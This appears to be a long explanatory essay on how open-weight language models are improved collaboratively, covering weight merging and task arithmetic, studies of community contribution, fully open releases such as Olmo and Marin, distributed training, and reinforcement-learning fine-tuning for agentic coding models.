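(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

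When a and b both equal 1, the contributors have repaired the same fault, so the sum counts the repair twice, which alone would give 3. The product ab also adds the remaining 1. Neither contributor could have noticed this term, because it is zero unless both have made changes. Averaging halves both changes, which corrects the double counting and reduces the product to a quarter.

The product matters much less when the changes are small. If the output should be 1.02 and each contributor adds 0.02 to a different weight, averaging their models gives 1.0201. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, which is one reason engineers can combine models. But a large model has dozens of layers and therefore an enormous number of these products, and nobody can tell from the weights which ones will cause problems.

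Software can go wrong in the same way. If two programmers each doubled a different factor in one formula, and the factors were on different lines, version-control software would merge both patches without reporting a conflict. But a reviewer could see the problem by reading the formula, or a test that checks for a result of 2 would fail and someone would remove one of the patches. A maintainer of weights might see only a drop in a benchmark score, with no line of code to inspect.

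### What merging can do

Engineers merge fine-tuned models, often with good results. Averaging the models' weights works best when they share a starting point and a task. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier many times with different settings and averaged the weights, keeping a version in the average only if it improved accuracy on images they had set aside. The merged model was more accurate than the best single version and took no more compute to run.

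Task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced the same year, works on the changes themselves. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones leaves a task vector, τ. An engineer can then add several task vectors to the original model:

θ_new = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

Here λ is a number that sets how strongly to apply the changes. The engineer finds a good value by trial. In the two-weight model, λ = 0.5 is the same as averaging, and λ ≈ 0.41 gives almost exactly 2, but finding that value requires already knowing the right answer. Subtracting the changes can also work. Ilharco and colleagues trained a language model on toxic text, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced how much toxic text it produced.

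Merging becomes harder as the tasks diverge. If training on contracts raises a weight by 0.3 and training on chemistry lowers it by 0.3, adding the vectors cancels both changes, and the merged model may lose some of each skill. Newer methods recover part of the loss by discarding the smallest changes and, where the vectors change a weight in opposite directions, keeping only the changes in the direction with the larger total. But each extra vector brings more chances of conflict, so success with five fine-tuned models is little evidence that merging would work for the thousands of contributions that a large software project absorbs.

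These methods also need models with a common ancestor, because very different weights can produce the same output. In the two-weight model, the weights (4, 0.5) and (1, 2) both give an output of 2, but averaging them gives a model that outputs 3.125.

For a similar reason, changes made to one base version don't reliably carry over to the next. If the first contributor has kept the instruction "add 1 to w₁" and the developer releases new weights of (1, 1.05), applying the instruction gives 2.1, which may be close enough. If the developer has instead fixed the fault and released (1, 2), the instruction gives 4. If the new model has three weights in a different arrangement, the instruction may not apply at all. Someone with a derivative of K2 could try moving their changes to K2.5, which Moonshot made by training K2 further, but not to K3.

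### Raffel's proposal

The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel thought better tools and research could overcome these obstacles. In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (2023), he objected that developers never update their pretrained models, so people use each one as it is until a better one appears. He pointed out that the programming language Python would lack sets, Unicode and thousands of bug fixes if it had never been updated after its first release. He wanted a large community to improve models continually, and he described what that would require.

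Contributors would need to send small updates. Raffel suggested adapters, small trainable networks added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. He called averaging a strong baseline for merging updates but warned that it can harm performance when contributors train on different kinds of data. He thought modular models might do better. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, contributors could change different sub-networks without overwriting one another's work.

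Testing may be the hardest part of the plan. Software tests mostly check whether a program gives the correct result, whereas a pretrained model is useful if people can adapt it to many tasks, so thoroughly testing one contribution could require fine-tuning the model dozens of times. Raffel hoped, but did not show, that maintainers could save money by applying the changes from an earlier fine-tuning run to the updated model. This would also bring models fine-tuned from older versions up to date.

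He also proposed software-style version numbers for models. A patch release would change some weights without noticeably harming performance on any supported task, a minor release might alter the architecture but keep most of the weights, and a major release would replace the model. K3 is a major release by that standard.

Part of the plan became working software in git-theta, an extension to Git, the version-control program that most programmers use. Raffel and Kandpal presented it at a 2023 workshop in *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*. Git-theta records which groups of weights have changed and helps users combine versions, but users still have to find out whether the combined model is any good. Adapters have become a routine way to fine-tune large models, and Ai2's FlexOlmo lets data owners train separate expert modules for a shared model. But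 the companies behind the leading open-weight models still train each one internally and publish it whole.

IBM and Red Hat tried to avoid merging weights in their InstructLab project. According to Red Hat's *What is an open source LLM?*, people contribute examples they have written or selected, software generates more examples from these, and the project retrains the base model on the result. Maintainers can read and reject a contribution, much as they would a software patch. But every round needs a new training run, and the maintainers still can't be sure what else the new examples will change. Red Hat writes that contributions "can lead to" regular improved builds, but gives no example of a model that improved this way.

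### Users who move on

Even with good merging tools, a model would need people who wanted to maintain it. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) examines collaboration on Hugging Face, where each model has a page for discussion and pull requests. In its data on 1.12 million models from May 2022 to December 2024, only 8.5% of models had any comments or pull requests. Activity around a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people, and outsiders who proposed edits mostly improved the documentation.

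People were leaving individual models but staying on the site, where total activity grew enormously. To see where they went, Choksi and her co-authors followed the users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. These users gathered around each new release, often to get it working on their machines, and soon left for the next one. The models with the most participants tended to show the clearest declines, whereas popularity usually helps an open-source software project last.

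Linåker and colleagues cite this work and call such users "nomadic". It makes sense for users to move on, because changing models is often much easier than changing, say, the framework beneath a large website. Developers also have little reason to stay with an old model, and they generally spend their computing power on training a better one rather than updating it.

The 8.5% figure probably overstates the neglect. Many of the models on Hugging Face are experiments or lightly altered copies that nobody expected to maintain, and the count leaves out collaboration on GitHub, Discord and Reddit. Choksi and her co-authors found at least one clear exception in Geneformer, a model of gene activity run by a group of researchers. Outsiders sent it substantial technical contributions, and the maintainer answered their requests.

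In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) analysed discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. They found that members valued work that outlasted any single model. Members praised llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and backed a common file format, GGUF, after repeated format changes had broken their tools. When llama.cpp proved unstable, one experienced member started a variant called KoboldCpp. This work on tools looks much more like open-source software, since contributors write code that others can read and patch.

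The forum's members also sometimes improved models together. The creator of WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model, could not afford to train larger versions, so other members donated computing power and trained models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They repeated the creator's training method at larger sizes, which avoided the problem of merging weights.

### What developers get back

In a September 2025 study, Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 14 open model projects about where outsiders had contributed. Outsiders had helped at nearly every stage, but small internal teams did most of the training. An interviewee from SpeakLeash, a Polish non-profit, thought that involving 300 people in training would be "very unoptimized". An interviewee from Ai2, which publishes far more than most developers, said that pretraining and post-training methods are closely guarded secrets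 at other developers.

The choice of projects strengthens this finding. The researchers began with the most downloaded models, noticed that none came from a community-driven project, and added several that did. If outsiders regularly improved the weights of base models, one would expect to see it in these community-driven projects.

Bug reports were among the most direct contributions. Ai2 found a bug in how PyTorch, the software library most laboratories use to build their models, shuffled numbers. Answer.AI also described the bug in a technical report, and PyTorch's maintainers fixed it in about two days. The fix benefited everyone who trained a model with the corrected version, whether the model was open or closed.

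Outsiders also improve training code. The start-up SynthLabs added reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common post-training method, to EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX library for its own use, then helped EleutherAI merge the work into the public version. Another research group adapted the library to an American national supercomputer and contributed its changes. EleutherAI's interviewee said that contributions this large were rare because few people have the skills and the work is enormous for anyone who does not need the feature. More people contribute to code for running models, since every user needs it.

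Data moves between laboratories too. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published Infinity Instruct, a dataset it had made for post-training its own models, and within three months outside developers had used it to post-train more than 130 models. Ai2 benefited from its own openness when researchers used its models to generate large numbers of fictional personas, which helped Ai2 produce more varied training data. Its interviewee called this "a big unblocker for the team".

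AI Singapore comes closest to sending improvements upstream as a Linux contributor would. It adapts Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma to South-East Asian languages, and has discussed features and plans with both companies' model teams. Google also worked with it on the fourth version of its SEA-LION model. AI Singapore wants all models to represent the region better, not just its own. Linåker and colleagues do not report how much its work changed Llama or Gemma, so this is stronger evidence that outside improvements can reach the base model than that any have done so.

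Benchmarks affect later models by showing developers what to fix. EleutherAI's evaluation library lets a researcher write a test once and run it on many models. The Beijing Academy told the interviewers that no single developer could build all the tests it needed. Outsiders contributed results to AfroBench, a benchmark of African languages, for models that its organisers had not tested.

The best example of outside research improving later base models also came from Ai2. Land and Bartolo studied "glitch tokens", which make a model fail in strange but repeatable ways. Some of these tokens are in the model's vocabulary but appear so rarely in its training text that it never learns to handle them. Ai2's interviewee said that their research was not "a direct contribution", but that it led to further work on how vocabulary affects the stability of training, which "made our models better". Ai2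 had to do that further work and pay for the new training runs, whereas a Linux maintainer who accepts a finished patch has much less left to do.

### Sharing the cost of research

In open-source software, users who find and fix faults lower the cost for everyone. Lambert (2026) argues in *How open model ecosystems compound* that open models have no equivalent feedback loop and that nearly all the cost of improving them falls on the developer. But he thinks laboratories can lower one another's costs by publishing what they have learned, and that Chinese companies do this especially well. A rival can learn from a detailed technical report which ideas worked, and so run fewer experiments.

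The saving could be large. Lambert estimates that research and development takes about 80% of the computing power behind a leading model, and the final training run about 20%. He bases this on Ai2's account of developing Olmo 3 and on a study of public cost information by the research organisation Epoch AI, and he attaches "meaningful error bars" to the estimate.

Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of spending on research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The proportions differed, and three companies plus Ai2 make a small sample. Epoch AI also notes that experiments may account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, because processors sit idle while engineers wait, debug or restart failed jobs.

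Suppose a laboratory spends 80% of its budget on research and 20% on the final run. If other laboratories' reports let it skip a quarter of its research, it saves 20% of its budget, as much as the final run costs. If they let it skip a tenth, it saves 8%. Lambert's argument doesn't establish which is closer to the truth. A laboratory still has to check that a borrowed idea works with its own data and hardware, and a report that omits failed experiments leaves others to repeat them.

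Another limit, according to Lambert, is that companies often improve open-source programs internally and keep the better versions to themselves, so the public versions fall behind. In May 2026 he wrote that no truly open recipe existed for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models. Two months later, Moonshot filled some of that gap by releasing K3's infrastructure code, but not the tasks and graders. Closed laboratories can read the same reports, but Lambert expects them to gain less because they are usually some months ahead.

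Lambert thinks these companies are unlikely to build on one base model without a formal consortium, even though it might seem cheaper still, because each company fits its model to its own hardware, data and software and keeps changing all three. A published method is easier to share. Epoch AI names two from DeepSeek, a laboratory with much less computing power than the American leaders. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory by storing a compressed record of earlier tokens, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) simplifies reinforcement learning by comparing several attempts at the same task. Moonshot used MLA in K2. Engineers can read and test such a method, as they can a software patch, and it can also work in a model that shares no weights with the original.

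### Inkling's borrowed parts

The open-weight model Inkling shows how much can pass between laboratories without anyone merging weights. It was released on 15 July 2026 by Thinking Machines, an American company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The company trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token.

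Thinking Machines writes that Inkling's mixture-of-experts design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks 6 of 256 experts for each token, and 2 more experts process every token. To avoid overloading a few experts, Inkling uses a method from DeepSeek-V3 that adjusts the experts' scores directly instead of adding a penalty to the training objective.

The company also used training data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places this data in Inkling's final training phase. Thinking Machines says more specifically that K2.5 and other open-weight models generated examples for a round of supervised fine-tuning at the start of post-training. This round used a small fraction of the computing power. Most of the computing power went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at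 tasks. K2.5 therefore influenced only what came after pretraining, and not the base model in the strict sense, which owes its expert design to DeepSeek.

The Chinese state news agency Xinhua cited Inkling in August as evidence that Chinese open-weight models now supply foreign developers with data and designs as well as models to fine-tune. That is fair, but getting the design or the data did not strictly require downloading weights. DeepSeek had described its architecture in a technical report, and a company can collect a model's outputs through a paid service if the provider's terms allow it. Open weights made the data easier to get, because a company that runs K2.5 on its own machines can generate as much text as it likes without a provider cutting off access.

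Inkling also relied on software that outsiders had built for earlier models. Thinking Machines worked with other companies to make Inkling run in several open-source programs, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists four that supported it from the first day, including llama.cpp. Programmers began llama.cpp in 2023 to run Meta's first Llama model on home computers. Three years later, few people had any use for that model, but llama.cpp could run a new one from a different company.

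DeepSeek and Moonshot can borrow from Inkling in turn. Thinking Machines reports that its method of encoding token positions works better than the more common one and is better suited to longer texts. It also added short convolutions, which mix information from neighbouring tokens. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, picked out both features as less common. DeepSeek or Moonshot could try them in its next model, but would need to run its own experiments and do another pretraining run.

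## What outsiders can do when data, code and checkpoints are released too

DeepSeek and Thinking Machines can use each other's reports because both can afford to pretrain a model. Landay and Marcus expect that releasing data, code and checkpoints as well would let universities and small companies take part in development too. There are now enough experiments on three model families to test that claim.

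*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete release by an established laboratory. Besides the checkpoints and code, Ai2 published 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text, the exact 5.9-trillion-token mixture it drew from them for pretraining, and its post-training data. Marin, which began at Stanford in 2024 and now belongs mainly to the non-profit Open Athena, publishes even its failed experiments. Nvidia's Nemotron, which Marcus calls truly open, is less complete because Nvidia releases "a good amount, but not all of the data" (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Outsiders can train their own models on the released data, but they cannot rebuild Nemotron exactly or prove that a particular document was not used to train it.

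### Removing or replacing a data source

Marcus's first example was a developer who wants to know whether a model would be safer if it weren't trained on Reddit. Ai2 has already trained the models for a small version of that test. In a 2025 project called DataDecide, Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 corpora, including versions of Dolma, the text behind Ai2's earlier models, with and without its Reddit portion. For each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens. Their benchmarks covered knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but they published the models, so the developer could test a matching pair for safety without training anything. The result might not tell the developer much about a large model, since a model with 1 billion parameters can do little harm whatever its training data.

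Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* include narrower swaps, in which Marin replaced only the Wikipedia text in Dolma, or only its scientific papers, with versions it had converted itself. In a related comparison of ways to turn web pages into plain text, Marin found that keeping some of the formatting helped the model predict a standard collection of test texts. Such a comparison is informative only if the rest of the training data stays the same, and nobody outside Moonshot can arrange that for K3.

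### Branching from a checkpoint

Researchers who have checkpoints can study one stage of training without repeating the earlier ones. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues, most of them at KAIST in South Korea, used this approach in 2024 to study how models learn facts. They took checkpoints from different points in the training of Ai2's first OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and resumed pretraining on the original data with a few invented passages mixed in. The facts in these passages were fictional, so the models could not have learned them earlier. Each time a model was trained on a passage, it became more likely to produce the fact, but this effect gradually faded. To the researchers' surprise, checkpoints from late in training were no better at learning new facts than earlier ones. The experiment required the intermediate weights and the original data, which are not included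 when only a finished model is released.

Branching also saves money. In *Project Greenhouse* (2026), academic researchers pretrained a 3.3-billion-parameter model for use in search. They wanted a second version that could read a passage in both directions but had no budget for another full run, so they went back to the checkpoint at 245 billion tokens and trained it differently for the remaining 42 billion. The branch took about 340 GPU-hours, against roughly 1,600 for the original model. (A GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour.) It scored 0.339 on CORE, a collection of general tests, against 0.458 for the original, although the two versions needed different scoring methods. The checkpoint also lacked the optimiser state, the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, so the researchers had to raise the learning rate slowly from zero again. Anyone who branches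 from a published checkpoint has the same problem if the developer doesn't release that state.

Developers use short training runs branched from a checkpoint to choose data. During the cooldown, a phase near the end of pretraining, they lower the learning rate and usually introduce their best text. A researcher can take a checkpoint from before the cooldown, run a brief cooldown with a candidate dataset added, and see which skills improve. Marin ran several of these for its 8-billion-parameter model, recorded them as public issues on GitHub, and used the results to choose the final data mixture. Marin borrowed the method partly from Olmo 2.

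### Searching the training text

Tracing an output to its source requires the data and a fast index, but no training. In 2025, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at Ai2 built OLMoTrace, which looks for stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training text. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents by how closely they relate to the answer. It searches more than 4 trillion tokens in a few seconds. In one example, an Olmo model writing a Tolkien-style story produced the line "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in a piece of *Hobbit* fan fiction.

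Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the output. Matching can also miss a source, because a model can paraphrase a document closely without sharing a long phrase with it. Exact matching therefore gives a minimum for how much a model repeats, which answers part of Marcus's question about repetition and generalisation. No one can establish even that minimum for K3. Ettinger and colleagues say that people can trace Olmo 3's reasoning, as well as its answers, to the training data.

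Outsiders can check for benchmark answers in much the same way. For its latest large model, Marin started from 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. The team's software removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark answer, 13.66 billion tokens in all, or about 0.05% of the text (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). Even a few hundred leaked answers can raise a model's benchmark score a lot, and this method misses answers that someone has reworded or translated. Since Marin publishes the code and the list of sources, outsiders can check whether a stricter rule finds more.

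Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how the Marin team found contamination from a stored maths dataset during the first cooldown of its 32-billion-parameter model. The team cleaned the data and ran the cooldown again. They also replaced a faulty method of shuffling the text, so comparing the two cooldowns would not show how much the contamination had raised the scores.

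Contamination can mislead researchers about training methods as well as scores. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments in which reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards improved a model about as much as correct rewards did. One explanation is that the model's training data already included the test problems, which nobody could rule out because the leading public experiments of this kind used open-weight models with undisclosed data. Ai2 released a set of reinforcement learning problems after removing any that overlapped with Olmo 3's earlier training text. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, also need to know what a model was trained on, and Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* lists them among the heaviest users of Olmo.

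### How far the fully open models trail

The scientific uses do not require a leading model, but a company choosing what to build on will care how well these models perform. Snowball, Marin's most recent finished model, has 67 billion parameters and uses 2 billion of them for each token. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. He rates it about equal to OpenAI's gpt-oss from August 2025. Snowball's average rank across Marin's benchmarks is 8.13 and gpt-oss's is 8.93 (lower is better), a difference well within the margin of error.

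Olmo 3 came closer to its rivals when it was new. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that Ai2 finished in December 2025 scored 78.1 on that year's AIME, a mathematics competition, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size scored 70.9. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Olmo scored 57.5 and Qwen 67.3. Ai2 trained its model on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba did, but Qwen 3 was already more than six months old. By October 2026, according to *Project Greenhouse*, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.487 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, while Ai2's newer Olmo Hybrid scored 0.417 with nearly twice as many parameters.

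These comparisons are between models far smaller than K3, and the best closed models are ahead of K3, so Snowball and Olmo are considerably more than nine to fifteen months behind the frontier.

Marin is trying to reduce it. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that the project's largest model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. It has 535 billion parameters, uses 23 billion of them per token, and trained on 18 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of the arithmetic operations in a pretraining run is

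C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters used per token and D the number of training tokens. This gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations for Marin's model. Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴. Marin has therefore carried out in public a run nearly as large as Moonshot's of sixteen months earlier. It still has to post-train the model, and Dial describes the aim as approaching the frontier, not making the model that end users would choose first.

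### Building a base model with outsiders

Besides publishing their materials, several projects have tried to involve outsiders in making a base model. The projects differ in which parts of the work they opened.

BigScience's BLOOM is the oldest of the large attempts. Linåker and colleagues count 250 organisations among its participants, with Hugging Face coordinating. From 2021, volunteers worked in groups. Some groups found and documented text sources for particular languages, and the resulting dataset covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Another group trained models with about 1.3 billion parameters to compare designs before the project committed its computing time. In 2022 a small engineering team trained the full model, with 176 billion parameters, for about three and a half months on 384 processors of the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. Members had a real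 say in the data and the design until that run began. The project trained the full model only once, so later ideas could only be used in a successor, if one was built.

Marin tries to keep the process open for longer. Someone with an idea first opens a GitHub issue stating what they want to test and why, then submits the code for review. Once the run starts, anyone can watch its measurements. Marin invites people to propose architectures, training algorithms, datasets and evaluations this way, and to run their own experiments with its software.

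Outsiders have influenced Marin's pretraining mainly through advice and public data. When the 32-billion-parameter run developed sudden jumps in its error, people following it offered opinions, and according to Marin some said the project was "doomed". Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that the team had to change the architecture partway through to save the run. For the 535-billion-parameter model, Hall says staff members led each part of the work, with Dial leading on architecture and the training recipe, and Held on data and evaluation. Marin had ten full-time staff by then.

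According to Feuer, researchers unaffiliated with Open Athena or Stanford first made substantial contributions with Snowball in October 2026. Their work was in post-training. Harshit Varma of Berkeley used a fine-tuning method that made Snowball better at working in a computer terminal. Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre trained it to correct its own mistakes, and Donghyun Lee, also of Berkeley, worked on the reinforcement learning software and trained a specialist coding model. These contributions came after two years of open invitations, so publishing everything is evidently not enough to attract contributors. Post-training may suit outsiders better because one person can finish a useful experiment with a few processors.

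FlexOlmo, designed in 2025 by Weijia Shi and colleagues at Ai2 and several universities, lets organisations train separate parts of a model on text they cannot share. Ai2 trains a model on public data and gives each data owner a copy. The owner adds a new expert sub-network beside the public one, freezes everything that came with the copy, and trains only the new expert and the small part of the router that decides when to use it. The owner then sends Ai2 the new weights but not the text. Because every owner has trained against the same frozen model, Ai2 can combine the experts without training them jointly. Training separate experts also avoids much of the conflict that arises when two people change the same weights. If an owner withdraws, Ai2 can remove their expert.

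Shi and colleagues tested models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. The combined model achieved an average relative improvement of 41% over the public one. They used stand-ins for private data, so the test shows that the method works technically, but not whether newspapers or hospitals would take part.

Training over the internet lets outsiders supply the processors. In a data centre, thousands of processors exchange corrections to the weights at every step, which home or office connections are much too slow to do. Participants in an internet run each train a full copy of the model for many steps on their own, then send a compressed record of how their weights have changed. If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and Δᵢ is the change from participant i, the next shared model is roughly

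θ_next = θ + η × (average of the accepted Δᵢ)

where η controls the size of the step. This is the averaging that engineers use to merge fine-tuned models. It is more dependable here because everyone restarts from the same weights each round and does not have time to drift far apart.

In March 2026, Clark's *ImportAI 449* described the largest such run. Covenant AI trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens with about 20 participants, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. Anyone could join without permission and might send useless or harmful changes, so validating software scored each submission and chose which to include. A blockchain coordinated the process. The model scored 67.1 on the knowledge test MMLU. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, scored 65.7 after training on nearly twice as many tokens, and INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model trained over the internet,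 scored 32.7. Clark calls the result impressive but a long way from the frontier, where developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips instead of about 160. By the estimate above, the run took about a fifth as much computation as Marin's.

| | Who chose the design | Who supplied the computing power | What an outsider could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Working groups, mostly volunteers | The French state, through Jean Zay | Languages, text sources and design, until the main run began |
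| Marin | Staff, after public experiments and comment | Donors, including Google and the Huang family's foundation | Code, data and experiments by proposal; post-training directly |
| FlexOlmo | Ai2 and its university partners | Ai2 for the shared model; data owners, in principle, for their own experts | One expert, which its owner can later withdraw |
| Covenant's 72B model | Covenant AI | About 20 participants | The updates they computed, but not the architecture or data |

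Of these projects, BLOOM gave volunteers the most influence over the base model, but it also depended most on a single grant of public computing time. In Covenant's run, outsiders owned the hardware but followed a training recipe designed by others. Widder and colleagues' point about concentrated resources applies even to Marin. Its largest run became possible because the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife gave it the computing power, as Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) acknowledges.

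### Small experiments and large runs

Few people can retrain a large model from a full release. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that this cost $2.75 million, excluding most of the research behind the model. *Project Greenhouse* says that most individual research groups could not reproduce the larger Olmo models.

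Developers make most of their decisions using smaller training runs. Ai2 worked out Olmo 3's recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the larger one. So that others could work the same way, it published a sample of 150 billion tokens for pretraining experiments and one of 10 billion for the stage that follows. Ai2 trained its 7-billion-parameter model at 7,700 tokens per second on each processor. At that speed and $2 per processor-hour, one pass through the larger sample would cost about $11,000. A pass through the smaller one would cost about $700, which a university group could pay to repeat many times.

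Small training runs predict the results of large ones surprisingly well. When DataDecide compared pairs of corpora, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion about 80% of the time. Marin trained a series of models called Delphi to forecast the error of a model that would need 300 times more computation. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast, published in advance, was within 0.2% of the result. Marin also used just over 1,000 small runs to choose the data mixture for its 535-billion-parameter model. Held's team sorted the text into 200 groups by topic and quality, varied how much of each group the small models saw, and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the proportions. An outsider with a new dataset could repeat part of that work and use the results to show Marin that the dataset belongs in the mixture.

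Benchmarks are a problem at small scale, because a small model often does no better than guessing at mathematics or code, and two datasets then look equally useless. Ettinger and colleagues deal with this by measuring how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, even when it would not have chosen it:

bits per byte = − log₂ p(correct answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

A lower figure is better. If one dataset raises the probability of a short correct answer from 1% to 3%, the model still gets the question wrong, but the researchers can see that the data helped.

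Some faults appear only in long runs or on real hardware. Dial found one that made a set of weights collapse about once in 10,000 steps, in about one run out of ten. Another appeared only after a model had trained on far more text than usual for its size. But he caught an unstable setting in a model that needed roughly 1/275,000 of the final run's computation, by raising one learning rate by a fifth. Small experiments can help a developer decide which ideas to try and which to drop, but someone still has to own the cluster and take the risk of the final run.

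*Project Greenhouse* avoids the expense by pursuing a more modest goal, a reranker, which is a program that sorts search results by relevance. Its researchers pretrained their model on ClimbMix, a public corpus from Nvidia researchers, using a single server with eight H100s. At Ai2's price of $2 an hour, the 1,600 GPU-hours would cost about $3,200. They then fine-tuned the model on public data. On one group of tests, it ranked results better than everything they compared it with except OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. On another, it came behind Sol and apparently Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The researchers concede that reranking may be easy for modern models. Even so, they can change any part of the process and run it again, which is what Landay and Marcus wanted outsiders to be able to do.

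Data such as ClimbMix also accumulates in a way that fine-tuned weights do not. Held notes that most of the text in Marin's 152 datasets came from a handful of open laboratories, and whoever builds the next fully open model can start with Marin's cleaned version. *The World Is Something We Make* (Recht, 2026) argues that shared datasets, code and benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning since the 1960s, and gives protein structure prediction as an example. Laboratories with private computing power may benefit most from this sharing. Google DeepMind won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures by combining decades of public data with private computing power, and any closed laboratory can download Marin's data too.

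Much less public data is available for post-training. In *There is no posttraining data commons*, Hall (2026) writes that people spent decades writing Wikipedia, answering questions on Stack Exchange and archiving the web for their own reasons, and language models were later trained on the results. Post-training requires tasks, which nobody had been collecting. Ai2 has published the problems it used for Olmo 3, but Feuer still found very little good public data for reinforcement learning when he set out to train Snowball. He writes that other new laboratories buy private datasets from brokers.

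## How agentic fine-tuning makes a specialised model

Two software companies have made or bought large collections of such tasks and used them to train open-weight models from Moonshot. Anysphere, usually known as Cursor after its coding tool, released Composer 2 in March 2026. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, announced Tenet in August. Both companies used agentic fine-tuning, in which a model practises long tasks with tools and learns from a grader's scores, and both have published detailed accounts of the training.

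### One update, step by step

An environment for a coding agent might hold a copy of a software project, a short bug report and a set of tests that the repaired program should pass. The model reads the report, then opens files, runs commands and edits code, receiving the result of each action before it chooses the next. If x is the report, a₁, a₂, … are the model's actions and y₁, y₂, … are the tools' responses, the model chooses action i with probability

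π_θ(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

where θ again stands for the weights. When the model stops, the grader runs the tests and gives the attempt a score, called the reward.

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so repeated attempts at one task take different routes. The developer collects a group of G attempts and calculates an advantage for each, which is its reward minus the group's mean:

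Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) ÷ G

Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The training software then moves the weights a small distance in the direction

A₁ ∇log p_θ(attempt 1) + … + A₄ ∇log p_θ(attempt 4)

where each ∇log p_θ is the direction that raises the probability of that attempt fastest. After the update, the model is slightly more likely to act as it did in attempts 1 and 4, and slightly less likely to act as it did in attempts 2 and 3. The developer then repeats the process with other tasks.

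In supervised fine-tuning, somebody must supply a good solution for the model to copy, but here the developer only needs a way to recognise one. The tasks must still suit the model's current ability, because if all four attempts at a task succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Cursor dealt with this by choosing harder tasks more often as training went on.

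The method is also crude because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A failed attempt might contain forty sensible commands and one bad edit, and the update makes all of them less likely. Sensible commands also appear in successful attempts, so the errors tend to cancel out, but only over many attempts.

DeepSeek's version of the algorithm, GRPO, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor left this step out because its rewards include small adjustments for things like style and length, so four correct attempts can have slightly different scores.

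| Rewards | Advantages | Advantages divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1.00, 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | +0.005, −0.005, −0.005, +0.005 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |

Because of the division, a trivial difference among four working programs changes the model as much as the difference between a working program and a broken one, instead of having a hundredth of the effect.

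### Choosing and preparing a base for Composer 2

Cursor had a commercial reason to train a model. It was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which left it little freedom to set prices (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026).

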